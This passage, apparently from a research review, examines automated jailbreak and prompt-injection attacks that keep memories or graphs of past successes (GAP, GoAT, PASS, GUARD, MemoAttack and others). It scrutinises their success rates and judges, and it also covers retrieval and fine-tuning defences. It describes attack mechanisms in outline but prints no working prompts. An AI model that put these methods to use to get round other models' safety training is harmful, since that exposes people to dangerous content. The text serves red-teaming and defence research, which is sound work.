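| General advice written by a person | 78.3% |
| Learned document, without separate measurement of tools | 76.9% |
| Learned document, without the rule for assigning credit | 87.5% |
| Learned document, complete | 93.2% |

The document learned without measuring the tools separately worked no better than having no document, so a record of past attempts can be useless if the attacker draws the wrong lessons from it. The target also carried out 72.5% of the unaltered harmful requests, so the complete system's 93.2% success rate includes many requests that needed no jailbreak.

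RedEvoAgent accepts a new version of its document only if that version does better on a held-back set of requests, and it takes its final results from a third set. This avoids the main objection to AutoDAN-Turbo's HarmBench results, but it doesn't guarantee that each revision is an improvement. In one experiment, a revision raised the harm score on the held-back requests from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered it on the final test from 28.8 to 20.8. The revision had shifted the document away from trying many different tools and towards repeating two. With only 20 held-back requests in that experiment, a bad revision could easily look good by chance.

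Knowing when a lesson applies is central to ASPIRE, a system for finding *prompt injection* weaknesses in AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. This differs from getting a model to answer a harmful request, but in both cases the attacker must decide what to remember.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons about how to conduct the search, such as when to abandon an approach that has stalled. The lessons come from turning points, where a decision clearly moved the search forward or halted it. Each entry states what happened, what to do about it and when the lesson applies, and has a label marking it as productive or cautionary.

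Before each decision, ASPIRE compares these lessons with the evidence it has gathered about the current target, and gives less weight to, or ignores, any that conflict with it. This should limit the harm from outdated lessons.

He and colleagues tested ASPIRE with and without this memory, using four attacker models on two benchmarks. Memory increased the success rate in all eight comparisons, by 5.5 to 8.5 points, and the gains averaged 6.9 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on the other. Here the success rate is the share of individual tests that worked, so it isn't comparable with the other rates in this section. The consistency across models suggests that the memory helps. But He and colleagues removed the whole memory at once, so it is unclear whether the warnings, the stated conditions or the ordinary records of success produced the gain. Removing ASPIRE's other store, a graph of how the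 target behaves, had a far larger effect, reducing the success rate to zero.

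## Graphs as the store of attack knowledge

When He and colleagues removed ASPIRE's graph, they also removed the information stored in it, so a plain list of the same facts might have worked just as well. Several jailbreak attacks also store what they learn in what their designers call a graph, and for most of them it is similarly unclear whether the graph works better than a list would.

### What a graph can hold

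Suppose an attack has tried two approaches ten times each after a flat refusal and ten times each after a partial answer:

| Approach | Successes after a flat refusal | Successes after a partial answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 45% |
| B | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 45% |

A list with one success rate per approach gives no reason to prefer either. A graph can have a node for each approach and each kind of response, with edges between them weighted by success rate. An attack that looks up the edges for the latest response will choose the approach with the higher success rate and, if the pattern holds, succeed 80% of the time.

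Edges can also record which elements occur together in successful prompts. Or they can connect separate lines of search, so that a stalled line can draw on a more successful one.

None of this strictly requires a graph. The table above holds the same four success rates, and a list of edges can represent any graph. AutoDAN-Turbo's library is a list, but it stores each strategy under a response, so it already records which strategies helped after which responses. A graph is useful if the attack follows the edges when it chooses what to do next, especially over several steps. A fair test of the graph would therefore keep the stored content and remove only the connections.

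### Search graphs and knowledge graphs

Papers use "graph" for two different things. A *search graph* records the attempts at a request. Its nodes are prompts with their responses and scores, and its edges show which attempts influenced which. TAP's tree is a simple example in which each attempt builds on a single parent, but in a more general graph an attempt can build on several others. The attack can discard the graph once it has finished with the request.

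A knowledge graph remains available after the search ends. Its nodes represent things that recur across requests, such as approaches, phrases or kinds of response.

A search graph can help on the first request, because several branches are already running and can use each other's results, whereas a knowledge graph that starts empty can help only on later requests. Evidence for sharing results between branches is therefore not evidence for keeping a lasting knowledge graph, or vice versa.

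### GAP and the 20.8% claim

GAP adds its shared buffer of past successes to TAP's branching and pruning. The buffer is a ranked list, and GAP gives the attacker model the ten highest-scoring entries. Schwartz and colleagues describe this as turning TAP's tree into a graph. A diagram of which attempts influenced which would be a graph, but GAP doesn't follow any edges when it selects entries for the attacker model. The buffer also carries over to later requests, so GAP doesn't fully fit either category.

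Schwartz and colleagues report that GAP's ASR is 20.8% higher than TAP's and that it uses 62.7% fewer queries. They tested both attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench:

| Attack | Attacker model | GPT-3.5 | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean ASR | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Vicuna 13B | 78% | 74% | 96% | 82.7% | 19.1 |
| GAP | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 96% | 96% | 94.7% | 10.8 |
| GAP | Mistral 123B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 7.1 |

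The 20.8% is a ratio. The difference between 98.7% and 82.7% is only 16.0 percentage points. To reproduce the published figure, one has to divide GAP's rate by TAP's for each target and average the three results:

(96/78 + 100/74 + 100/96)/3 − 1 ≈ 20.8%.

Dividing one mean ASR by the other would give 19.3%. The 62.7% reduction in queries does come from dividing the means.

In the headline comparison, GAP also uses a much larger attacker model than TAP. When both use Vicuna, GAP still leads by 12.0 points and needs 43.2% fewer queries. Most of the lead therefore remains, which is decent evidence that sharing helps. On Qwen, the two attacks have the same ASR, but GAP needs an average of 11.6 queries, compared with 16.4 for TAP. TAP already succeeds on almost every request there, so any benefit has to be a reduction in queries.

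Schwartz and colleagues also converted successful text prompts into images and tried them on GPT-4o. GAP succeeded on 46% of requests with the smaller attacker model and 44% with the larger one, compared with 40% for TAP. If this test used the same 50 requests, GAP led by three requests and two requests respectively, which is too few to conclude much.

It is unclear whether GAP's gains came from sharing attempts between branches or between requests. Emptying the buffer after every request would leave only the sharing between branches, but Schwartz and colleagues report no such run. They illustrate the sharing between requests with a diagram in which the search trees get smaller over four requests, but they don't report how many queries GAP needed early and late in the list. They also don't compare different ways of organizing the same stored attempts, so their results support sharing in general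 but don't show that a graph works better than another way of storing attempts.

### Graph of Attacks

Graph of Attacks, or GoAT, makes more use of the connections. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues based it on Graph of Thoughts, a method that lets a language model combine several lines of reasoning on one problem. Each round works much as in TAP, but a controller then selects which attempts the attacker model will see in the next round.

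The attacker model receives the attempts within a set number of edges of the target's latest response. Two prompts with the same parent, for instance, are two edges apart, one up to the parent and one down. Changing the edges would therefore change what the attacker model receives.

Akbar-Tajari and colleagues argue that GAP's branches share few insights, because GAP prunes everything except its top-scoring attempts. This seems overstated, since GAP's buffer collects successes from every branch. But ranking by score does hide failures, and the attacker model could use fewer queries on one branch if it were shown what had already failed on others. GoAT selects attempts with a method adapted from minimum spanning trees (sets of edges that connect every node with the lowest total weight), which is meant to give the attacker model more varied information.

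They report up to five times the success rate of earlier attacks against robust models like Llama, with fewer queries to the target but moderately more computation by the attacker. Five times is the best case, and large ratios are easiest to achieve when the earlier rate is low. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 4% of requests with Llama 2 in its original tests, and five times that would be only 20%.

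Any lead GoAT has over TAP can't be credited to the graph alone, because the two methods also differ in ways that have little to do with sharing between branches. GoAT's filter is stricter, and its worked examples include the reasoning that led to each successful prompt. Worked examples can matter a lot: PAIR's ASR against Vicuna fell by 17 points without them.

### PASS

*Formalization Driven LLM Prompt Jailbreaking via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes PASS, an attack whose graph is a true knowledge graph. PASS rewrites a request step by step in more formal language. A small neural network chooses each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to how well its choices worked.

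After a successful attack, PASS extracts the formal terms the attack used and adds them to the graph. Each node holds a term with its synonyms, definition and symbols, and the edges show how terms relate to each other. When a new request arrives, PASS identifies its category, uses embeddings to find relevant entries in the matching part of the graph, and adds them to the request. This is a form of GraphRAG, a general technique for giving a language model background information from a knowledge graph.

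PASS succeeded on 99.0% of AdvBench requests with DeepSeek-V3 and 92.9% with Qwen3-14B. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, the rates were 96.8% and 85.7%. None of the five other attacks in the comparison exceeded 27% on any of these tests.

A gap this wide is reason to examine the comparison closely. PAIR succeeded on about 1% to 2% of requests, and in three of the four tests it did worse than sending the harmful requests unaltered. The judge may partly explain this, because its criteria for success mention conveying the information in formal symbols or technical terms, as responses to PASS's prompts tend to do. An ordinary answer to one of PAIR's prompts might be less likely to meet those criteria.

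PASS has not been tested without its graph. It also carries knowledge forward in the weights of the network that chooses its steps, so even a clear improvement over time could come from the network alone. Wang and colleagues argue that a graph suits formal knowledge because such knowledge consists of terms and explicit relations. This is a reasonable argument for the design, but they never compare the graph with a plain glossary of the same terms.

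### STAR-Teaming

The most recent of these systems, *STAR-Teaming* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), links strategies to responses, much like the example with approaches A and B. It combines several cooperating language models with a "Strategy-Response Multiplex Network". A multiplex network has more than one layer of connections. For example, a city map might have one layer for bus routes and another for train lines, with stations where passengers can change between them.

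The network groups the search space into *communities*, clusters whose members have similar meanings. The attack uses these communities to choose strategies, so as to avoid repeatedly trying slightly different forms of the same idea.

Suppose an attack has twelve strategies in three communities of four, and every strategy in one community works while the other eight fail. Trying strategies in random order takes (12 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 2.6 attempts on average and nine at worst. Trying one strategy from each community in turn takes 2.0 on average and three at worst. The average saving is modest, but the second method avoids the long runs of failure that use up a budget. The saving depends on members of a community failing together. If they don't, one failed attempt could lead the attack to abandon a community that contains a working strategy.

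Jung and colleagues claim a higher ASR than existing methods with less computation, though their abstract gives no figures for either. They also claim that the network makes a model's weaknesses easier to interpret. This could help a developer even if the ASR stayed the same, because a cluster of related strategies that all work suggests a broader weakness than a single successful prompt does.

They write that extensive experiments validate the network's effectiveness. The most informative experiment would compare the network with an attack that has the same strategies and past responses but searches them one by one, as AutoDAN-Turbo does. Beating AutoDAN-Turbo itself would be weaker evidence for the network, because the two systems also differ in which models they use and how those models work together.

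### GUARD and the test against a list

GUARD is the oldest of these systems and has the most useful test of its graph. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website, but between 29 and 47 of them, depending on the target, no longer worked. They hoped that parts of the old prompts would still be useful, so they split the prompts into fragments and sorted the fragments into eight categories by function.

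In the resulting graph, each category is a node joined to its fragments, and more common fragments have heavier edges. To write a new prompt, GUARD picks one fragment from each category, favouring the common ones, and a language model combines them into coherent text. If the target refuses, another model suggests changes, for up to ten rounds. GUARD then splits each successful prompt into fragments and adds them to the graph, so the graph counts as an attack memory.

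Jin and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of choosing fragments, on four target models:

| How GUARD chose fragments | Range of success rates |
|---|---|
| From an unsorted list | 18.6–33.2% |
| From each category, all fragments equally likely | 75.2–78.8% |
| From each category, using the graph's weights | 78.6–86.0% |

Nearly all of the graph's large advantage over the list comes from choosing one fragment per category, as the middle row shows. Jin and colleagues explain that random picks from an unsorted list tend to produce long, repetitive prompts that are hard to understand. Eight labelled lists would solve that problem without a graph.

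The weights add between 1.6 and 7.2 points, depending on the target. If this test used the same 500 questions per model as GUARD's main results, the smallest gain is eight questions. The weights measure how common a fragment is, not how well it works.

GUARD's graph doesn't even use the connections between fragments. Jin and colleagues define the probability of moving from fragment j in one category to fragment k in the next as

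P(j → k) = Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the weight of fragment k. The right-hand side doesn't depend on j, so GUARD's choice in one category has no effect on its choice in the next. In the cook's terms, basil is no more likely after tomato than after anything else. As defined, the procedure is the same as drawing from eight separate weighted lists.

The revised version of *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 86.0% on Vicuna 13B down to 68.2% on Claude 3.7. It still gives the average as 82%, which fits the four models from the first version, but the seven rates in the revised version average 77.6%.

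These rates may also overstate the attack's success, because GUARD counts a response as a success when it is sufficiently unlike a refusal. If the request were for a pizza recipe, a short history of pizza could count. However, people in a survey rated GPT-3.5's jailbroken responses as harmful, which gives some support to the rate for that model.

Neither version includes a test in which GUARD stops adding its own successes to the graph, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from learning and how much from the 78 prompts that people had already written.

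## Whether stored knowledge causes the gains

Zhang and colleagues built an attack called MemoAttack and ran it with and without its memory on the same requests, a kind of test that GUARD lacks. Their results are the most direct evidence so far on whether memory makes jailbreak attacks stronger.

For stored knowledge to explain the gains and be worth collecting, attacks with a memory must beat attacks without one under equal conditions, and the memory must be the reason. The advantage must also justify the effort of filling the memory. The successes recorded by the judge must be real, since an attack could otherwise just be learning how to score well with that judge.

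### How MemoAttack manages its memory

MemoAttack searches for prompts much as TAP does but adds a memory of general approaches. It records how often each approach has moved an attack forward and how often it has completed one. MemoAttack favours approaches with good records but also tries those it has rarely used.

It does this with Thompson sampling, a statistical method from 1933. Suppose a cook has three recipes. The first has turned out well 6 times in 10, the second is new, and the third has failed all 10 times. For each recipe, the cook draws a random success rate from the range that its record makes plausible, then cooks the recipe with the highest draw. If the cook starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the draw for the new recipe is higher than the draw for the first about 42% of the time, while the draw for the third is higher than the first only about 0.2% of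 the time. The cook therefore keeps trying new recipes but almost never returns to the one that failed.

MemoAttack also accounts for how well an entry fits the current request and whether the attack has just used it. New entries start on probation. The attack retires entries that stop working and retries them only occasionally, but it can reinstate them if they start working again. This should limit the harm from stale entries.

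### MemoAttack against other attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked three open-weight models, using 150 AdvBench requests for each and at most 80 attempts per request. They ran three older attacks with the same attacker model, judge and budget:

| Target | MemoAttack | GAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.3% | 84.7% | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 57.3% |
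| Qwen3.5 | 93.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 52.7% |

MemoAttack beat the next-best attack by 10 to 12 points on each target, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On Kimi K2.5, for example, MemoAttack succeeded on every request where GAP did, and on 16 more.

Among the older attacks, GAP and AutoDAN-Turbo carry knowledge from one request to the next, while TAP doesn't. Both beat TAP by more than 20 points on every target. Zhang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either over TAP, so this result independently supports the earlier claims. GAP's simple buffer of successes did better than AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library on two of the three targets, but it is unclear how much practice AutoDAN-Turbo had before this test. Its original learning stage took about 50,000 queries, and a much shorter one could have left it with a poor library.

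MemoAttack practised on 100 AdvBench requests that were not in the test, which avoids the main problem with AutoDAN-Turbo's HarmBench results. But AdvBench is repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520. A random draw would put about five of these among the practice requests and seven among the test requests. An approach that worked once is more likely to work again on a similar request, so AdvBench results probably overstate how well any attack with a memory works.

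TAP's success rate also varied more between groups of requests than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the requests and divided them into three groups of 50. At a success rate of about 55%, chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 7 points between groups, but TAP's was 22 to 23 points on all three targets. On Kimi K2.5, the published mean and standard deviation imply that TAP succeeded on 32% of one group, 54% of another and 78% of the third. Learning can't explain this, because TAP carries nothing from one request to the next. Something besides the requests may have changed between runs, which makes TAP's average an unreliable baseline.

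### Removing the memory

To find out what each part of MemoAttack contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed parts one at a time and attacked Qwen3.5 with the same 150 requests. The table adds TAP for comparison:

| Version | ASR | Standard deviation between groups | Attempts per success | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% | 3.1 points | 12.1 | 16.6 |
| No new entries during the test | 86.0% | 8.0 points | 19.5 | 28.0 |
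| No probation or retirement | 82.0% | 6.0 points | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Memory entries chosen at random | 78.7% | 9.0 points | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 12.0 points | 25.4 | 40.7 |
| TAP | 52.7% | 23.0 points | 31.2 | 54.3 |

Removing MemoAttack's memory lowered the ASR by 21.3 points and more than doubled the attempts per success. Judging from the figures, the full system succeeded on 90%, 94% and 96% of the three groups, and the version without memory on 60%, 72% and 84%. The full system's lowest rate was higher than the other version's highest, so the variation between groups, though wide, doesn't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that memory helps MemoAttack, at least against Qwen3.5.

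Even without its memory, though, MemoAttack beat TAP by 19.3 points. So nearly half of its 40.7-point lead over TAP must come from something other than memory, perhaps better instructions to the attacker model or whatever made TAP's results so uneven. Comparing MemoAttack only with TAP would greatly overstate the effect of its memory.

The memory also helped little when MemoAttack chose entries at random. The ASR was only 6.7 points higher than with no memory, and each success took slightly more attempts. The attack evidently needs a good way to choose entries. Random choice ignores both an entry's record and its fit with the current request, so it is unclear which matters more.

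A memory gives the attacker model more text to work from, which can help even without learning, as PAIR's fixed worked examples did. This extra text alone probably explains only a small part of the 21.3 points, because the random version supplied the same kind of text and gained little.

Much of the useful knowledge was stored before the test. When MemoAttack could reuse its existing entries but not create new ones, it reached 86.0%, about two-thirds of the way from the result with no memory to that of the full system. When it could create entries freely but had no probation or retirement, it reached only 82.0%. Adding entries without removing the bad ones may be worse than adding none, but the two versions differ by only six requests, too few to be confident which is better.

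Memory appears to help much more when fewer attempts are allowed. After 20 attempts per request, the full system had succeeded on 90.0% of requests and the version without memory on 20.7%. By 80 attempts, the gap had shrunk from 69 percentage points to 21. As in the ten-approach example, allowing many attempts obscures much of memory's effect.

But the results at 20 attempts also suggest that the table may make the removed parts look more important than they are. By then, the best of the older attacks had succeeded on 62% of requests, while none of MemoAttack's reduced versions had exceeded 50%. Zhang and colleagues fixed the system's settings in advance and did not test others, so a reduced version might do better with settings chosen for it.

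MemoAttack's memory may help because the target apparently kept failing in much the same way, which is when memory should save attempts. In a part of the logs covering 232 requests, the system credited memory entries with successes 294 times, and 169 of those credits went to a single family of related approaches. RedAgent's successes were similarly concentrated, but frequent use alone doesn't explain the lead in MemoAttack's logs, because the leading family succeeded in 34% of its uses, compared with 13% for all other entries.

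### When the memory pays for itself

MemoAttack fills its memory in a start-up phase, which ends once it has succeeded on 50 requests. This took 1,145 attempts. Using the averages in the table, simple arithmetic gives the number of requests needed to recover that cost:

1,145 / (40.7 − 16.6) ≈ 47 requests.

These averages count every failed request as 80 attempts, so much of the saving comes from failing less often. If we count only successful requests, memory saves about 13 attempts per request, and the attacker needs about 86 successes to break even. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,090 successes AutoDAN-Turbo needed to break even with PAIR. The units differ slightly because MemoAttack's attempts include prompts it discarded before they reached the target.

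The start-up phase needed only about 23 attempts per success with failures included, whereas the version without memory needed about 57. During start-up, MemoAttack can show the attacker model a few revisions that worked earlier, but it does not yet choose among named entries. If the start-up phase was also run on Qwen3.5, either its requests were easier or these simple hints provide much of the benefit of the full memory. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that used only the hints, so we can't tell how much the more elaborate system adds.

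They did run the full system on 400 requests in sequence against Qwen3.5, and it needed fewer attempts as it went on:

| Position in the sequence | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 19.7 |
| 51–100 | 17.3 |
| 101–200 | 16.1 |
| 201–400 | 11.0 |

An attack that learns should produce this pattern, but so would a sequence whose later requests happened to be easier. Zhang and colleagues do not report running the version without memory on the same sequence, which would distinguish the two explanations. They also set aside only 300 requests for testing, so it is unclear where the other 100 came from. If any were repeats, practice on the same requests could explain some of the improvement.

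### Whether the judge counts real successes

MemoAttack counts an attempt as successful only if the judge scores the response 10 out of 10, which is a strict threshold. However, the same judge guides the search and decides the final result, whereas Liu and colleagues used a separate classifier to decide the final results for AutoDAN-Turbo. Memory makes this more of a problem, because if the judge wrongly gives a response full marks, MemoAttack credits the memory entry behind it and becomes more likely to use that entry again. Its memory could gradually fill with entries that exploit the judge's errors.

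Zhang and colleagues asked three outside experts to rate 100 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's score was within one point of the experts' average on 92% of the responses, and when the two differed, the judge's was usually lower. But the sample had ten responses at each score from 1 to 10, so only ten counted as successes. Because 10 is the top score, any errors on those ten would be scores that were too high. Even if the experts had agreed with all ten, the true share of false successes could plausibly be as high as 26%.

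All 100 responses also came from Kimi K2.5, while the removals used Qwen3.5. A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the responses. In *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

### Useful answers and empty ones

A success rate also hides how useful the answers are. Souly and colleagues created StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 harmful requests and a graded scoring method, partly because they found that many reported jailbreaks produced vague or incoherent answers. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the method calculates

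score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone asks for a pizza recipe and gets a short history of pizza. If the history rates 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, it scores 0.25. A judge that checks only for a refusal would count it as a complete success.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated responses by an average of 0.48, and PAIR's judge overrated them by 0.15. StrongREJECT's main method and HarmBench's classifier were each off by about 0.01.

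They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make the target's answers worse. To separate willingness from ability, they tried the jailbreaks on a model that had lost its safety training and so would answer anyway, and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. The pattern generally held in both tests.

An attack that stores whatever avoids a refusal could therefore accumulate approaches that produce poor answers. MemoAttack's strict threshold should reduce this risk, but Zhang and colleagues report no StrongREJECT scores to confirm that it does. AutoDAN-Turbo's low StrongREJECT average suggests that MemoAttack's results could look less impressive on a graded score. The ranking of the attacks might not change, though, since AutoDAN-Turbo came first on both measures in its original tests.

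### How judges do on difficult responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the harshest audit of judges, compares the verdicts of four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. The labelled responses came from four open-weight models, which were given HarmBench requests in five ways, including PAIR. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

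This doesn't mean that judges are nearly useless in ordinary tests. The sample contained only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already marked as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. But an attack's success rate depends on exactly these marked responses. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives the share as 78%, apparently because it swapped two percentages.)

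StrongREJECT agreed well with people in its own tests, so why did it do so badly here? One reason is that repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% after 20 attempts, and

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55% after 80.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, as MemoAttack does.

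Random mistakes of this kind can't easily explain MemoAttack's lead, because TAP and the version without memory made more attempts per request and so had more chances to benefit from a false success. The greater danger is a consistent mistake that the attack can learn to exploit through its memory. There is some evidence that this can happen when an attack learns from a judge. For one target, *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares an attack that used a judge's scores to improve its prompts with a similar attack that did not. A different judge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 48% of the time for the first attack, about what guessing would give (50%), and 64% of the time for the second.

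Other checks of judges give mixed results. In a small comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's classifier matched human judgments more closely than the other judges tested. In the harsher audit, the same classifier was right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to unaltered requests. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of responses, and the share of harmful responses that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points.

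Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), an automated judge agreed with each of two people on 81% to 82% of responses, while the two people agreed with each other on only 76%. More detailed scoring instructions may help. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring lacked criteria for particular requests. Adding such criteria reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%.

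### Comparing success rates from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they measure the same quantity and do so accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper whose success rates measure different quantities. One attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B the same harmful requests repeatedly, without any jailbreak. With 50 responses per request, at least one succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, although the two studies used different judges. The tests of MemoAttack did not include repeated plain requests, so it is unclear how well 80 repetitions would have done.

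Even when two rates measure the same quantity, a judge can distort them differently. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, an attack succeeds on half of all requests against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge's errors on the first model are mostly failed attacks counted as successes, while its errors on the second are mostly missed successes.

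Comparing attacks across papers can be misleading. In the original tests of each attack, GAP's best average was 98.7% and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 57.7%, but the two papers used different requests, targets and judges. When Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks under the same conditions, GAP led by about 9 points on two targets and trailed by 3 on the other.

### Other models and independent replications

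Zhang and colleagues did not attack any proprietary frontier models, citing the cost of so many repeated calls. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) report high success rates against several recent proprietary models with a different attack that reuses earlier discoveries, but they used only 50 requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested no defences against MemoAttack, and they tested the attack without its memory on only one target. The benefit of memory could be quite different against a model that fails less predictably, or a service that can detect and block repeated attempts.

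No independent team appears to have replicated MemoAttack yet. The closest thing to a general check is *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and run them under the original conditions. The new success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above.

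This is fairly encouraging for the field, but the method favours agreement with the original papers. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for errors and revise the code. They did not do this when an attack exceeded its published rate.

The 21.3-point benefit from MemoAttack's memory is larger than any gap Fang and colleagues found. The 7.3-point benefit from adding entries during the test is much closer to their average gap, so it could more easily shrink or disappear in a replication. The full system and its reduced versions share most of their code, so some errors would affect them equally and cancel out. But the reduced versions also use settings chosen for the full system, which could exaggerate the benefit of memory, and a replication that reused those settings would not reveal whether they do.

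## Defences that keep a store of known attacks

Defenders can also store attacks that have worked, or facts about dangerous subjects, so that the target stops failing in the same ways. When a new prompt arrives, the defence searches this store with the same embedding and retrieval methods that attackers use.

### Safety Context Retrieval

One simple defence puts a few examples of refused requests in front of every user's prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, found that a fixed set of examples helps little against an attack the examples don't cover. They tested such a set on three small open models against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024. The attack succeeded on 53.4% of requests with no defence and on 40.6% with the fixed examples. On one model, Qwen, it succeeded slightly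 more often with the examples than without them.

Their alternative, Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), picks examples to suit each prompt:

1. The developer fills a base with harmful requests, each with a refusal beside it. Chen and colleagues started with 50,000 undisguised requests from a public dataset.
2. When someone identifies a new attack, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests and adds the disguised versions to the base. A well-aligned model supplies the refusals, which is easy because it answers the plain request.
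3. For each incoming prompt, SCR uses embeddings to find the most similar harmful requests, usually four. It places them and their refusals before the prompt, with an instruction to answer safely.

Suppose a model that must never give out pizza recipes does so when people ask in Latin. The developer translates twenty forbidden requests into Latin, adds a refusal to each and puts them in the base. The next time someone asks for a recipe in Latin, the model first receives four examples of refused Latin requests. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model and can use the same base to protect several models.

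This defence works only if a few examples are enough to change the model's behaviour and retrieval can find them among thousands of others. Chen and colleagues tested these conditions separately. When they put four examples of the right attack before each prompt, the average attack success rate fell below 10%. To test retrieval, they added a few examples of one attack to stores of 500 to 50,000 entries. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, an attack that nests a request inside another task, 8 to 16 examples were enough for retrieval to find the right kind almost every time. Retrieval was less accurate for an attack that translates the request. Chen and colleagues attribute this to multilingual prompts already in the store and don't think it weakens the defence.

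The complete system did less well than the first of these tests suggests. The table shows average ASRs over the three models, including a slightly different figure for the fixed examples against Skeleton Key:

| Attack | Examples added for this attack | No defence | Fixed examples | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100 | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 100 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
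| ReNeLLM | 100 | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| PAIR | None | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | None | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

SCR at least halved the ASR in every row. But Skeleton Key still succeeded on 20.4% of requests, and on 32.6% with Qwen, even though retrieval almost always found examples of it. The weak point seems to be the model, which can comply even when given four matching refusals. Increasing the number of examples from two to four reduced the average ASR over Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM only from 18.5% to 16.2%.

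On a set of exam questions, SCR increased the running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. More than half of the extra time went on processing the longer prompts. SCR also nearly doubled the GPU memory needed, because the retrieval model is about as large as the models it protects.

Chen and colleagues call the defence harmless because it barely affects scores on standard tests. The average on school mathematics problems fell from 70.3% to 69.1%, and the average on general knowledge stayed at 63.3%. But those questions don't resemble jailbreaks. The base contains only refusals, so harmless requests that resemble an entry are most at risk of being refused. If someone asked in Latin how to store tomatoes, the defence would still place several refusals of Latin requests before the question. Chen and colleagues report no test of false refusals on such requests.

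### Rapid Response

A developer can also retrain part of the system on the attacks it has seen. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argue that no defence yet resists every jailbreak, so developers should learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They assume that a developer can recognize a harmful answer only after the system has given it.

Their main defences use a *guard*, a separate model that screens each prompt before the target answers. They start with a step called proliferation, in which a language model takes an observed jailbreak and writes similar ones for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

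- fine-tuning the guard on them, along with harmless prompts
- retrieving the five most similar attacks and showing them to the guard
- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- training a simple classifier on their embeddings
- writing extra safety instructions to add to the user's prompt.

They tested these on six kinds of attack, including PAIR and the escalating conversations of Crescendo, with three target models. Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the ASR by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions that the guard had not seen. Adding all the extra examples from proliferation reduced the average ASR over both sets from 12% to about 1.3%.

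This is the closest to a direct comparison between training and retrieval. Retrieval reduced the ASR less than fine-tuning did for the same number of observed attacks, but it worked better on altered versions than the text patterns or the embedding classifier. The result doesn't necessarily apply to SCR, which shows its examples to the target instead of a guard, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare SCR with Rapid Response. They object that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget other abilities, but this is less of a problem when developers fine-tune only the guard, as Peng and colleagues did.

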